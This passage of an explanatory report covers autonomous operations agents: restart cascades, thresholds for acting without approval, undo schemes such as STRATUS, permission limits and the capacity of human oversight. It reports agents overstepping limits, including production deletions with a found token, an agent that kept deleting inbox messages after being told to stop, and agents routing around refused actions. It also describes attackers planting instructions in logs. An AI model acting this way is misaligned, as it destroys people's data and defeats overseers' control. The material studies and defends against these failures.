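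New servers then began starting before their network settings had arrived, so they failed one health check and passed the next. The repeated changes overloaded the health-checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of service. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched that failover off. According to AWS, the disruption ended at 2:20 the next afternoon, fourteen and a half hours after it began. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove at once when health checks fail.

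### A restart that makes things worse

An operations agent adds one more controller to systems like this. Suppose the shop has ten copies of the payment service, each able to handle 80 calls a second. Customers make 500 payments a second, and checkout resends a failed call up to twice. The agent finds that four copies are nearly out of memory and restarts all four at once.

If a share $f$ of calls fails, checkout sends $500(1 + f + f^2)$ calls a second. The service completes a share $1 - f$ of these, and when it is overloaded, that equals its capacity:

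$$500(1 + f + f^2)(1 - f) = 500(1 - f^3) = \text{capacity.}$$

With six copies left, capacity is 480, so $f$ is about 0.34 and checkout sends 730 calls a second.

| | Working copies | Capacity per second | Calls per second | Calls for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restart | 10 | 800 | 500 | 50 |
| Agent restarts four | 6 | 480 | 730 | 122 |
| Agent restarts two more | 4 | 320 | 1,109 | 277 |

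The agent removed 40% of the capacity, and the load on each remaining copy more than doubled. Those copies now respond slowly and report errors, much like the ones the agent has just restarted. If the agent concludes that they have the same fault and restarts two more before the first ones are back, the load more than doubles again.

Meanwhile, the autoscaler raises the number of copies from 10 to 17 because the working copies are at 100% processor use, above its target of 60%. The database has connections for only 10 copies, so some of the new ones cannot connect and reject payments. The agent treats the connection errors as another fault and restarts those copies too.

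Every controller has followed its rules and responded reasonably to a real reading, so an investigator who read only the agent's log would find a series of sensible restarts. The cause is the timing of those restarts. If the agent had restarted one copy at a time, the other nine could have handled 720 calls a second, no payment would have failed for lack of capacity, and checkout would have had nothing to resend.

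### Many agents with the same model

Several agents can agree on a wrong diagnosis, and sharing a model makes this more likely. Suppose three agents are each wrong in 20% of incidents. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

of incidents. Now suppose they share a model, and that in 10% of incidents the evidence misleads the model whichever agent is using it. Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but all three are wrong together in slightly more than 10% of incidents.

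There is little direct evidence about how strongly such errors are linked in operations. Wu provides the closest evidence, from a daily job in which a language model reviewed the system's output. The model caught real faults, including an invented claim, but it had the same kinds of defect as the programs it reviewed. It once reported that a text was truncated when it was complete.

Shared errors could do more harm across many companies than within one. During the AWS outage, customers who tried to start new servers got the message "insufficient capacity". The servers existed, but AWS's management system had lost its leases on them. An agent that took the message literally might keep trying, or request more servers than it needed in case some failed. If thousands of companies ran agents on the same model, many would probably do the same within minutes, adding requests to a system that recovered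 only after engineers limited its work. No such incident is on record. Human engineers can misread an error message too, but they would not all respond so quickly or in the same way. Mixing models from different makers, as the Kiro team does for hard judgments, may not help much here, since every model would receive the same misleading message.

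## When can an agent safely act without asking?

An agent can reasonably act alone if it is likely enough to be right, given how much harm a mistake would do. That likelihood can be much lower if the action can be undone, so designers of autonomous agents put much of their effort into making actions reversible. But an agent's chance of being right is hard to estimate in an unfamiliar incident, and no agent can take back a payment that has reached somebody else's bank account. Companies therefore also limit how much damage a mistake could do.

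### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the online shop loses $500 for every minute that payments are down, and an engineer would take 30 minutes to respond. An agent that takes the right action immediately saves $15,000 compared with waiting. A wrong action costs $200,000 more than waiting would have. If $p$ is the chance that the action is right, the agent should act when

$$p \times \text{benefit} > (1 - p) \times \text{harm}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit} + \text{harm}}.$$

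Here the threshold for acting without asking is 200,000 / 215,000, or about 0.93. An agent that is right nine times in ten should still wait for the engineer, because acting would cost the shop an average of $6,500 per incident.

Now suppose the shop can undo a wrong action quickly, which cuts the loss to $10,000. The threshold falls to 10,000 / 25,000, or 0.40, so the agent may act even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. But if the undo fails one time in ten and the shop then loses the full $200,000, a wrong action costs $29,000 on average and the threshold rises to 0.66.

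The threshold also depends on how soon a person could take over. If an engineer is at a desk and would respond in four minutes, acting alone saves only $2,000. The agent would then have to be 99% sure, or 83% sure if it could reliably undo the repair. So an agent could reasonably make a repair without approval at 3 a.m. but need approval for the same repair at noon.

### Why the agent's chance of being right is hard to know

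For a common repair, a company can count how often the agent gets it right. If an agent has restarted stuck programs correctly 42 times in a row, the company can be 95% confident that $p$ is above 0.93, because an agent at exactly 0.93 would get 42 in a row right less than 5% of the time. If being able to undo the repair lowers the threshold to 0.40, four correct restarts in a row are enough. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that run networks, applies this idea to each category of incident. An agent earns authority through its results in that category and automatically loses it if too many repairs fail within a set period.

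A new kind of incident has no such record, and the agent's overall success rate is a poor substitute. On SREGym, Claude Code's success rate fell from 61% on older problems to 28% on new kinds of failure. An agent that assumed its usual 61% would act on these new failures without asking, even though its actual success rate is below the 0.40 threshold and it should have called somebody.

Another company's record doesn't help much either. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) warns that every report of an operations agent in production comes from the operator that built it, and nobody has independently replicated the results. One such agent, DualLane, reportedly had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. If each of those errors cost $200,000, DualLane would just miss the shop's threshold of 0.93.

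Agents can also estimate their own chance of success, but they tend to overestimate it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for estimates before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand, with less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Agents gave the most accurate estimates when the researchers told them to look for bugs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks.

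In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) directly studied the decision to act or ask. They derived the same threshold as above and proved that consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance of being right raises the expected loss. They then gave eight models tasks such as deciding whether to approve a loan or predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. In 66% of the combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. One model tended to act once it had a 53% chance of being right, while others usually asked for help even above 90%. A company that replaces the model in its agent may therefore unintentionally change how often the agent asks for help.

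Training improved the decisions but not the accuracy estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to compare the expected costs, after which it made almost no mistakes when the prompt included its accuracy. When they removed that number, the model made one up, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. The tasks did not involve running software, but an agent in a new kind of incident has the same problem, since nobody can tell it how accurate it is.

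### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

If nobody can say how likely the agent is to be right, the other way to make acting safer is to reduce the harm it does if it is wrong. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a research agent of the same name that follows a rule called Transactional No-Regression, under which a completed repair attempt must never leave the system worse off than before.

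To apply the rule, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad the situation is. It gives each state $s$ of the system a severity

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of violated service agreements and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w$ set how much each of these counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. Its mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. STRATUS keeps the changes unless the severity has risen, in which case an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last one. STRATUS can then retry from the original state with a different plan, up to nine times.

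In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent stops a service to replace its software, which raises the severity from 15 to 22. The new version works, so the severity falls to 11 and STRATUS keeps the change. In another example the new version is also faulty. The severity rises to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15. Customers still suffer while the severity is at 30, so undoing a wrong repair reduces the harm but does not remove it.

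STRATUS rejects any command it cannot reverse, or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested how much undo and retry contribute, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
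| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 1 minute |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 20 minutes |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 14 minutes |

STRATUS solved 69% of the 13 problems, while the best earlier agent solved 46%. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible because a failed repair makes the next attempt harder.

STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on ITBench, but in 8 problems it relied on restarts, which this benchmark rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting.

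A repair can also lower the severity without fixing the fault. Restarting the shop's leaking payment service would clear the alerts, so STRATUS would accept the restart even though the leak remained. The weights can hide harm too. If an alert counts for 1 and a violated service agreement for 5, an action that clears six alerts but violates one agreement lowers the severity by 1, and STRATUS accepts it.

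### Three assumptions that production can break

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Chen and colleagues say their software enforces all three, but a production system can break each of them.

STRATUS assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. A lock ensures this among its own agents, but it doesn't stop other programs or people from making changes. Suppose STRATUS records the payment service's settings, including the number of copies, ten, and begins a repair. During the repair, traffic rises and an autoscaler adds seven copies. The repair fails, and STRATUS restores the recorded settings, which removes the seven extra copies while the shop needs them.

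*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) demonstrated the same danger with files and databases. In one test, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action returned the database to its original state, but deleted the new row along with the table. In another test, a second writer changed a file after an agent had edited it, and restoring a saved copy erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two had edited separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. A safer undo therefore first checks whether anyone has changed the object since the agent did.

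STRATUS also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Suppose the agent tries to clear a backlog by resending 300 stuck payment requests, and the bank has already charged some of those customers. Undo can put all 300 requests back in the queue, but it can't return the money. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when outside systems are involved.

The third assumption, a "bounded risk window", is that each repair has a limited number of commands. The limit keeps a repair short and simple, but one command can still do enormous harm. An agent limited to 20 commands could use the first to set the number of copies of the payment service to zero at every site. Harm can also appear after STRATUS has accepted a repair. Doubling the payment service's memory allowance may reduce the severity at once but cause other programs on the same machines to run out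 of memory hours later.

### Actions that nothing can undo

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for an exact undo. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent undoing the change must be able to restore that state without help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition, because PocketOS could not restore the data without its host, which had a copy.

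A sent payment fails the third condition. The shop can issue a refund, but this is compensation, a new action that makes up for the earlier one. By then the customer may have missed a rent payment, and the shop may have paid a fee. Disclosure is even harder to undo, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible, and proposes that software mark such steps clearly before a person relies on an undo button.

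For actions like these, the agent has to be almost certain before it acts alone. If wrongly deleting the shop's order history would cost $5 million and a correct deletion would save $15,000, the agent would have to be 99.7% sure. The company would need to see about 1,000 correct deletions in a row to be confident of that. It would do better to require approval every time, or to make the action reversible for a while. For example, the shop could keep deleted records for 30 days, or hold outgoing refunds in a queue for an hour.

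*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that the ability to undo actions was the rarest capability, especially for actions with outside effects, such as payments and deletions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that companies decide in advance which actions can be compensated for, and require explicit permission for the rest.

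It is hard to classify actions by how easily they can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and put 115 of them in the least reversible of five classes. When Sufi then reviewed 148 ratings, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. Many of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see the change and who could reverse it. A company that relies on such a list should check it against its own systems.

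### When waiting is one of the choices

The simple threshold compares acting with waiting for a person, but an agent can also look for more evidence. Suppose the shop's agent is 80% sure of a repair, and the harm from a wrong one is $200,000. Acting now would lose an average of $28,000. A two-minute query would settle the question at a cost of $1,000 in lost sales. If the query confirms the diagnosis, the agent acts and saves $14,000. If not, it calls an engineer two minutes late. On average this gains

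$$0.8 \times 14{,}000 - 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

compared with calling the engineer immediately.

Dai, Yan and colleagues built this choice into an agent in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (July 2026). They treat a repair as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent makes a series of choices under uncertainty and must keep risk below a limit. At each step, it can carry out a repair, gather more evidence, call a person, or deliberately do nothing.

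The objective and the constraint are

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

$\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many incidents. The reward $r_t$ at step $t$ is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or a call to a person, and negative for a failed repair. The cost $c_t$ records a false remediation, a repair that fails or makes matters worse. The factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Dai and colleagues set the limit $\varepsilon$ at 0.10 so that successful repairs could not offset an unlimited number of harmful ones.

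The agent also rejects a proposed repair if it could affect too many services, if it would be too hard to reverse, or if five separate predictors disagree too much about its outcome. A single score would miss important differences between repairs. In one example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of working, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to reverse.

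Dai and colleagues tested the method on a train-booking application made up of 41 services, into which they injected faults.

| Method | Resolved | False remediations | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Constrained method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Constrained method without the three risk checks | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

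The constrained method made 39% fewer false remediations than the playbook. But it asked a person for help in more than a third of decisions, and Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved even if the person resolved it. In a fairer test, they adjusted several methods to ask for help about 34% of the time. The constrained method still had the fewest false remediations, 11.4% against 13.8% for the next best.

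The constrained method exceeded its 10% limit, with a measured rate of 11.2%. When Dai and colleagues tightened the limit to 5%, the measured rate was 7.8%. They call the limit a hard requirement but concede they cannot formally guarantee it, because it depends on the training data covering whatever happens later. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, more than one in six of the repairs the agent carried out alone went wrong. That failure rate would be acceptable at the shop's threshold of 0.40 but far too high at 0.93.

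In a simulated failure of the payment service, the risk checks prevented a potentially harmful restart. The playbook would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The agent scored the restart at 0.59 for irreversibility, just above the limit of 0.55, so it rejected the restart and redirected the service's connections instead. The incident was over in 52 seconds. A slightly lower score would have allowed the restart, so a company would need to know how accurate these scores are.

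The agent asks for help less often when the engineers are busy. When their workload was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it referred only 2.8% of decisions to them. This is partly sensible, because busy engineers take longer to respond, so waiting for them does more harm. But engineers are often busiest during large, unfamiliar outages, when a mistake does the most damage and the agent's chance of being right is hardest to judge.

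The test also had two limits that matter for the shop. The agent chose from 12 predefined repairs and could not, for example, select which version to roll back to. A repair counted as successful if the readings recovered within 60 seconds, so restarting a service with a slow memory leak would have passed even though the leak remained.

### What a canary costs

A canary release is another way to limit the harm from a wrong change, but it takes time to produce an answer. Suppose 0.1% of payments normally fail, which is all that a 99.9% reliability target allows, and the shop wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. Each version then has to handle

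$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.002 \times 0.998\right]}{(0.002 - 0.001)^2} \approx 23{,}500 \text{ requests.}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the shop sends 2% of its 500 payments a second to the new version, that version gets 10 a second and the test takes 39 minutes. Small increases take much longer to detect than large ones.

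| Failure rate of the new version | Requests per version | Time at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | about 78,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 1% | about 1,050 | Under 2 minutes |

If the new version fails twice as often, the canary causes about 24 extra failed payments. Releasing that version to everybody for the same 39 minutes would cause nearly 1,200. For an ordinary release, that protection is well worth the delay.

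If an emergency has stopped payments for everybody outside the canary, waiting 39 minutes costs $19,500, more than the $15,000 the agent saves by not waiting for an engineer. But a large improvement can be detected much sooner. If a repair cuts the payment failure rate from 40% to 0.1%, a few dozen requests will show that it works. The agent could then release the repair and keep comparing versions to check whether it has introduced a smaller fault.

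If an agent checks the results every minute and stops as soon as it sees a difference, false alarms become much more common, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) recommends statistical tests designed for repeated checking, which keep the rate of false alarms fixed however often the agent checks. With these tests, the agent can also stop a very bad release early.

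### Limiting what the agent can do

Thresholds and tests reduce the number of wrong actions an agent takes, and permissions limit what those actions can affect. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose that each level of authority should have its own permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and duties to reverse failed changes. They found fairly strong evidence for such protections in agents that only read, but much weaker evidence in agents that make changes. Recorded failures give some idea of what particular limits can achieve.

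If an agent has its own identity, a company can deny it permissions that an engineer has. This could have prevented the deletion that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro. AWS could have let the engineer delete the environment but required a second person's approval before Kiro did so. A separate identity won't help if the company gives the agent the same broad permissions as the engineer.

The PocketOS deletion would have failed if the token that the agent found had worked only for web domains. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Google gives its agents temporary, narrow permissions like these and has Actus carry out their changes.

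Rate limits help when the harm comes from repetition. A limit of one restart at a time would have prevented the overload that the shop's agent caused by restarting four payment copies at once. Rate limits would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent caused its damage with a single request. A company should also limit how much one request can affect.

Separating reading from writing keeps an investigation from turning into an unplanned repair. Yang and colleagues divide their agent into parts with different permissions. One part plans the investigation but can't run commands. Another runs read-only commands. A third can change the system, but only with commands from an approved list, and it records each one. With this design, PocketOS's agent could have reported the mismatched credentials, but it would have had to pass the deletion to the third part, whose approved list presumably wouldn't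 have included it. Yang and colleagues criticise STRATUS for combining reasoning with execution. The criticism applies to its mitigation agent, which both plans and makes changes, but its detection and diagnosis agents can only read.

Tools and commands used for reading can sometimes also make changes. A service mesh, the layer that carries traffic between services, can report on that traffic and redirect it, so Zhao and colleagues insist on separate access for reporting and redirecting. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with "SELECT", the usual command for reading, can call functions that change data. In their review, an AI suggested classifying a browser's search tool as read-only, missing an option to save the results to a file.

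### Telemetry that an outsider can write

Operations agents learn about a system from its logs, which outsiders can influence because a program may record a customer's name, a search term or the text of a failed request. A conventional monitoring tool counts or stores this text, but a language model processes it the same way as its instructions. An attacker could place text in a log that the agent mistakes for an order. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list this among the risks of using AI in production, and Bilal and colleagues include it in their threat model. They also warn of compromised evidence. Without hiding any instructions, someone who can produce enough false errors may lead an agent to conclude that a healthy service is broken.

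The safest approach is to treat telemetry as evidence about the system, never as permission to act. The agent that reads the logs should have no power to change anything, and the program that checks a proposed action should take its rules from people, never from the logs. A second source of evidence helps guard against false readings. For example, if the logs show that payments are failing, the agent can make a test payment before it acts.

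None of the deletions described earlier involved an attack of this kind. The closest case is Wu's personal assistant, in which a model mistook error messages for news. If the software had labelled each piece of text with its source, it could have rejected the error messages before the model read them.

Waghmare and Sufi tested one protection against such attacks on recordings of agents at work. Once an agent had read any data, their guard required approval for every action that could send information outside, unless the destination was on an approved list. The recordings contained 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, and the guard would have held all 29 for approval. A simpler rule that required approval only for changes would have caught 18. The other 11 involved web requests, which count as reading but can also send information out.

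These results come from replaying recordings of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they don't show how an agent or an attacker would have adapted to the guard. Across 1,209 harmless recordings, the guard would have asked people for approval 1,904 times. That is only nine more requests than under the simpler rule, but still about three for every two tasks.

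## Can people still oversee changes made at this pace?

Five engineers who review 40 changes a day, at 15 minutes per change, spend a combined 10 hours. Four times as many changes would take 40 hours, the full working day of all five. People can't keep checking every change at that pace, and recent measurements show that they don't. They can still set limits in advance, examine a few risky changes closely and check records afterwards, but each of these methods lets some mistakes through.

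### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI tools at different times, so the study compares each developer's output before and after starting, and accounts for general trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

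The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably explains only part of the rise. The researchers' main estimate is that it increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

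The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers handled much of the difference.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

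The number of pull requests without human review has grown faster than their share, because the company now handles more pull requests overall. Out of every 100 in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. The company now handles about 310 in the same time, and 99 of them have none, roughly nine times as many. The number that reviewers commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, so the increase didn't come from reviewers doing less.

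Giving reviewers AI tools doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but the results don't suggest that this solved the problem. AI-written code may also take longer to review. He et al. found that it took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, although it went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

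### What merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, though the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Neither figure is a good measure of quality, because the checks before merging had changed. If a reviewer approves without reading, a faulty change merges as easily as a sound one.

Reverts, the changes that undo earlier ones, are better evidence because they come after release. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests, so their share of all pull requests fell slightly. A lower share can still mean more failures. If a company reverts 2% of 1,000 changes, it has 20 reverts. If it later reverts 1.5% of 3,000, it has 45, and the service's error budget is no larger than before.

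A revert rate also counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by reverting the change. In the online shop, an engineer who found the leaking cache might switch it off with a feature flag or release a repair, and neither would count as a revert. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become hard to maintain. They looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found no clear increase, but they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files. Their results are fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but to learn whether the running service got worse, the company would have to trace its incidents and downtime back to the changes that caused them.

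### Four forms of oversight

The study concerns code before release. An operations agent also acts on the running system, where people have four main ways to oversee it.

| Form of oversight | What the person sees | How long they have | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or proposed change | Usually seconds, during an outage | Effects that the command doesn't reveal, and dangerous requests among many harmless ones |
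| Approving a class of action | A rule, such as "may restart one copy at a time" | As long as they like, in advance | Bad actions that fit the rule |
| Interrupting | Actions as they happen | Until the harm is done | Fast actions, and anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Reviewing afterwards | The whole record and its results | Hours or days | Harm that nobody can undo, and cases outside the sample |

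Companies can also change what they ask people to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that request approval once for a whole plan, and others that request it only before an agent leaves a sandbox, an isolated area where its actions can do little harm.

### Do people catch dangerous requests?

Most data on how often people approve an agent's actions comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding tool's permission requests, and the company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval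 may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't take it as a sign of growing trust in the agent.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

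Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than 80% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Part of the reason may be that the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A request to restart the shop's payment service is also hard to judge if it omits how many copies will stop at once. The engineer needs to see the result of a dry run next to the command.

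Anthropic uses its test to argue for replacing most approvals with an automated check, which it sells as part of the product. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and adding the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more. But the testers were working in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. An engineer responsible for a payment service would presumably read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

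*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. It contrasts an agent that sends a reviewer five requests a day, which the reviewer can read properly, with one that sends five hundred. Asking reviewers about larger decisions may also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

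### Deciding in advance

Rules for whole classes of action should save attention, because a person decides once and the software applies that decision many times. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes, such as spending money or deleting something.

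The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Writing rules protects people only if they are willing to write "never", and these participants mostly weren't. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people approved 133 when asked, and rules automatically allowed the other 15.

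Engineers know their systems better than Yan's participants knew the simulated agent's tools, and they can write narrower rules, but they also write very broad ones. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

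Even a narrow rule can permit bad actions. A rule that lets the shop's agent restart one copy at a time would also let it restart the leaking payment service every twelve hours for months.

### Stepping in during or after the event

The ability to interrupt an agent is useful only if a person can do it before the harm occurs. If an agent takes an action every ten seconds, and an engineer needs a minute to notice a problem and stop it, the agent completes six more actions. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A control such as Google's "Red Button" works outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. Refusing a single action is a weaker control. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents normally look for another route after a refusal, so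 a person who objects to the goal has to stop the task as well as the command.

Review after the event gives people time to think, but they still have to choose what to read. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a week, 10 of them harmful, and an engineer examines 50 at random. The chance of finding at least one harmful change is about

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

An engineer who reviews the changes with the largest blast radius, or those after which an alarm returned, should do better. But the evidence may be out of date by the time of the review. QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), the abstract of a talk on learning from incidents, warns that models, prompts, tools and permissions may have changed before the investigation ends. Each action's record therefore has to include the versions of all four, or nobody will be able to reproduce what the agent did.

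### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

All four forms of oversight need people who can recognise a bad repair. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes such people harder to find.

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest. The operators also have to watch the automatic system, although people can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. When the system fails, they must take over a process they haven't been controlling, so they begin without a clear picture of its state. Their skills have also faded because they no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded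 that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Suppose a team of five handles 100 incidents a month, 90 of them routine, so each engineer deals with 20, mostly easy. If an agent takes over the routine ones, each engineer deals with two, both hard. The first engineers to work this way can draw on years of earlier practice, but later recruits can't.

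J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, applies this argument to AI in his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. He says that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. He bases this on accounts of real incidents, which show that it can happen but not how often.

### Should engineers keep practising?

Google's engineers and Anthropic's Palcuie disagree about what to do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work can't keep up with the volume. They would rather engineers set limits for the agents.

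Palcuie asks what an engineer learns from approving a rollback that Claude suggested and that worked. He says senior responders are good because they have been through painful failures. Junior responders would lose the easier incidents they used to learn from, and might be badly prepared for the first incident the model can't fix. He also worries about motivation, since engineers woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause. He says he is undecided, and he too would like agents to take over standard repairs so that people can work on prevention.

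There is little direct evidence from operations on whether using AI erodes people's skills. Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's engineers fear losing their skills, but their fear doesn't show that they are losing them. Other professions provide better evidence. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

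In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks normally left to automation, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

If operations are similar, each side is partly right. An engineer can look up the command for a rollback, so forgetting it matters little. Losing the ability to work out that a release caused the slow payments would matter more, because Google's own plan depends on people who can diagnose failures. Engineers need that skill to deal with the incidents AI Operator can't explain and hands over to them, and human experts need it to verify the answers Google uses to test its agents.

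Engineers can practise outside real outages. Google's book on site reliability engineering recommends a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers work through a past incident, and warns that people on call for very quiet systems lose touch with production. It offers no controlled comparison of teams that drill and teams that don't. Still, drills cause far less downtime than reserving real incidents for people. If a team handled nine routine outages a month by hand and each lasted 15 minutes longer as a result, downtime would rise by 135 minutes, about three times what a 99.9% availability target allows. Engineers can also practise with less effort by writing down their own diagnosis before opening the agent's.

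### Does a log of reasons make an agent auditable?

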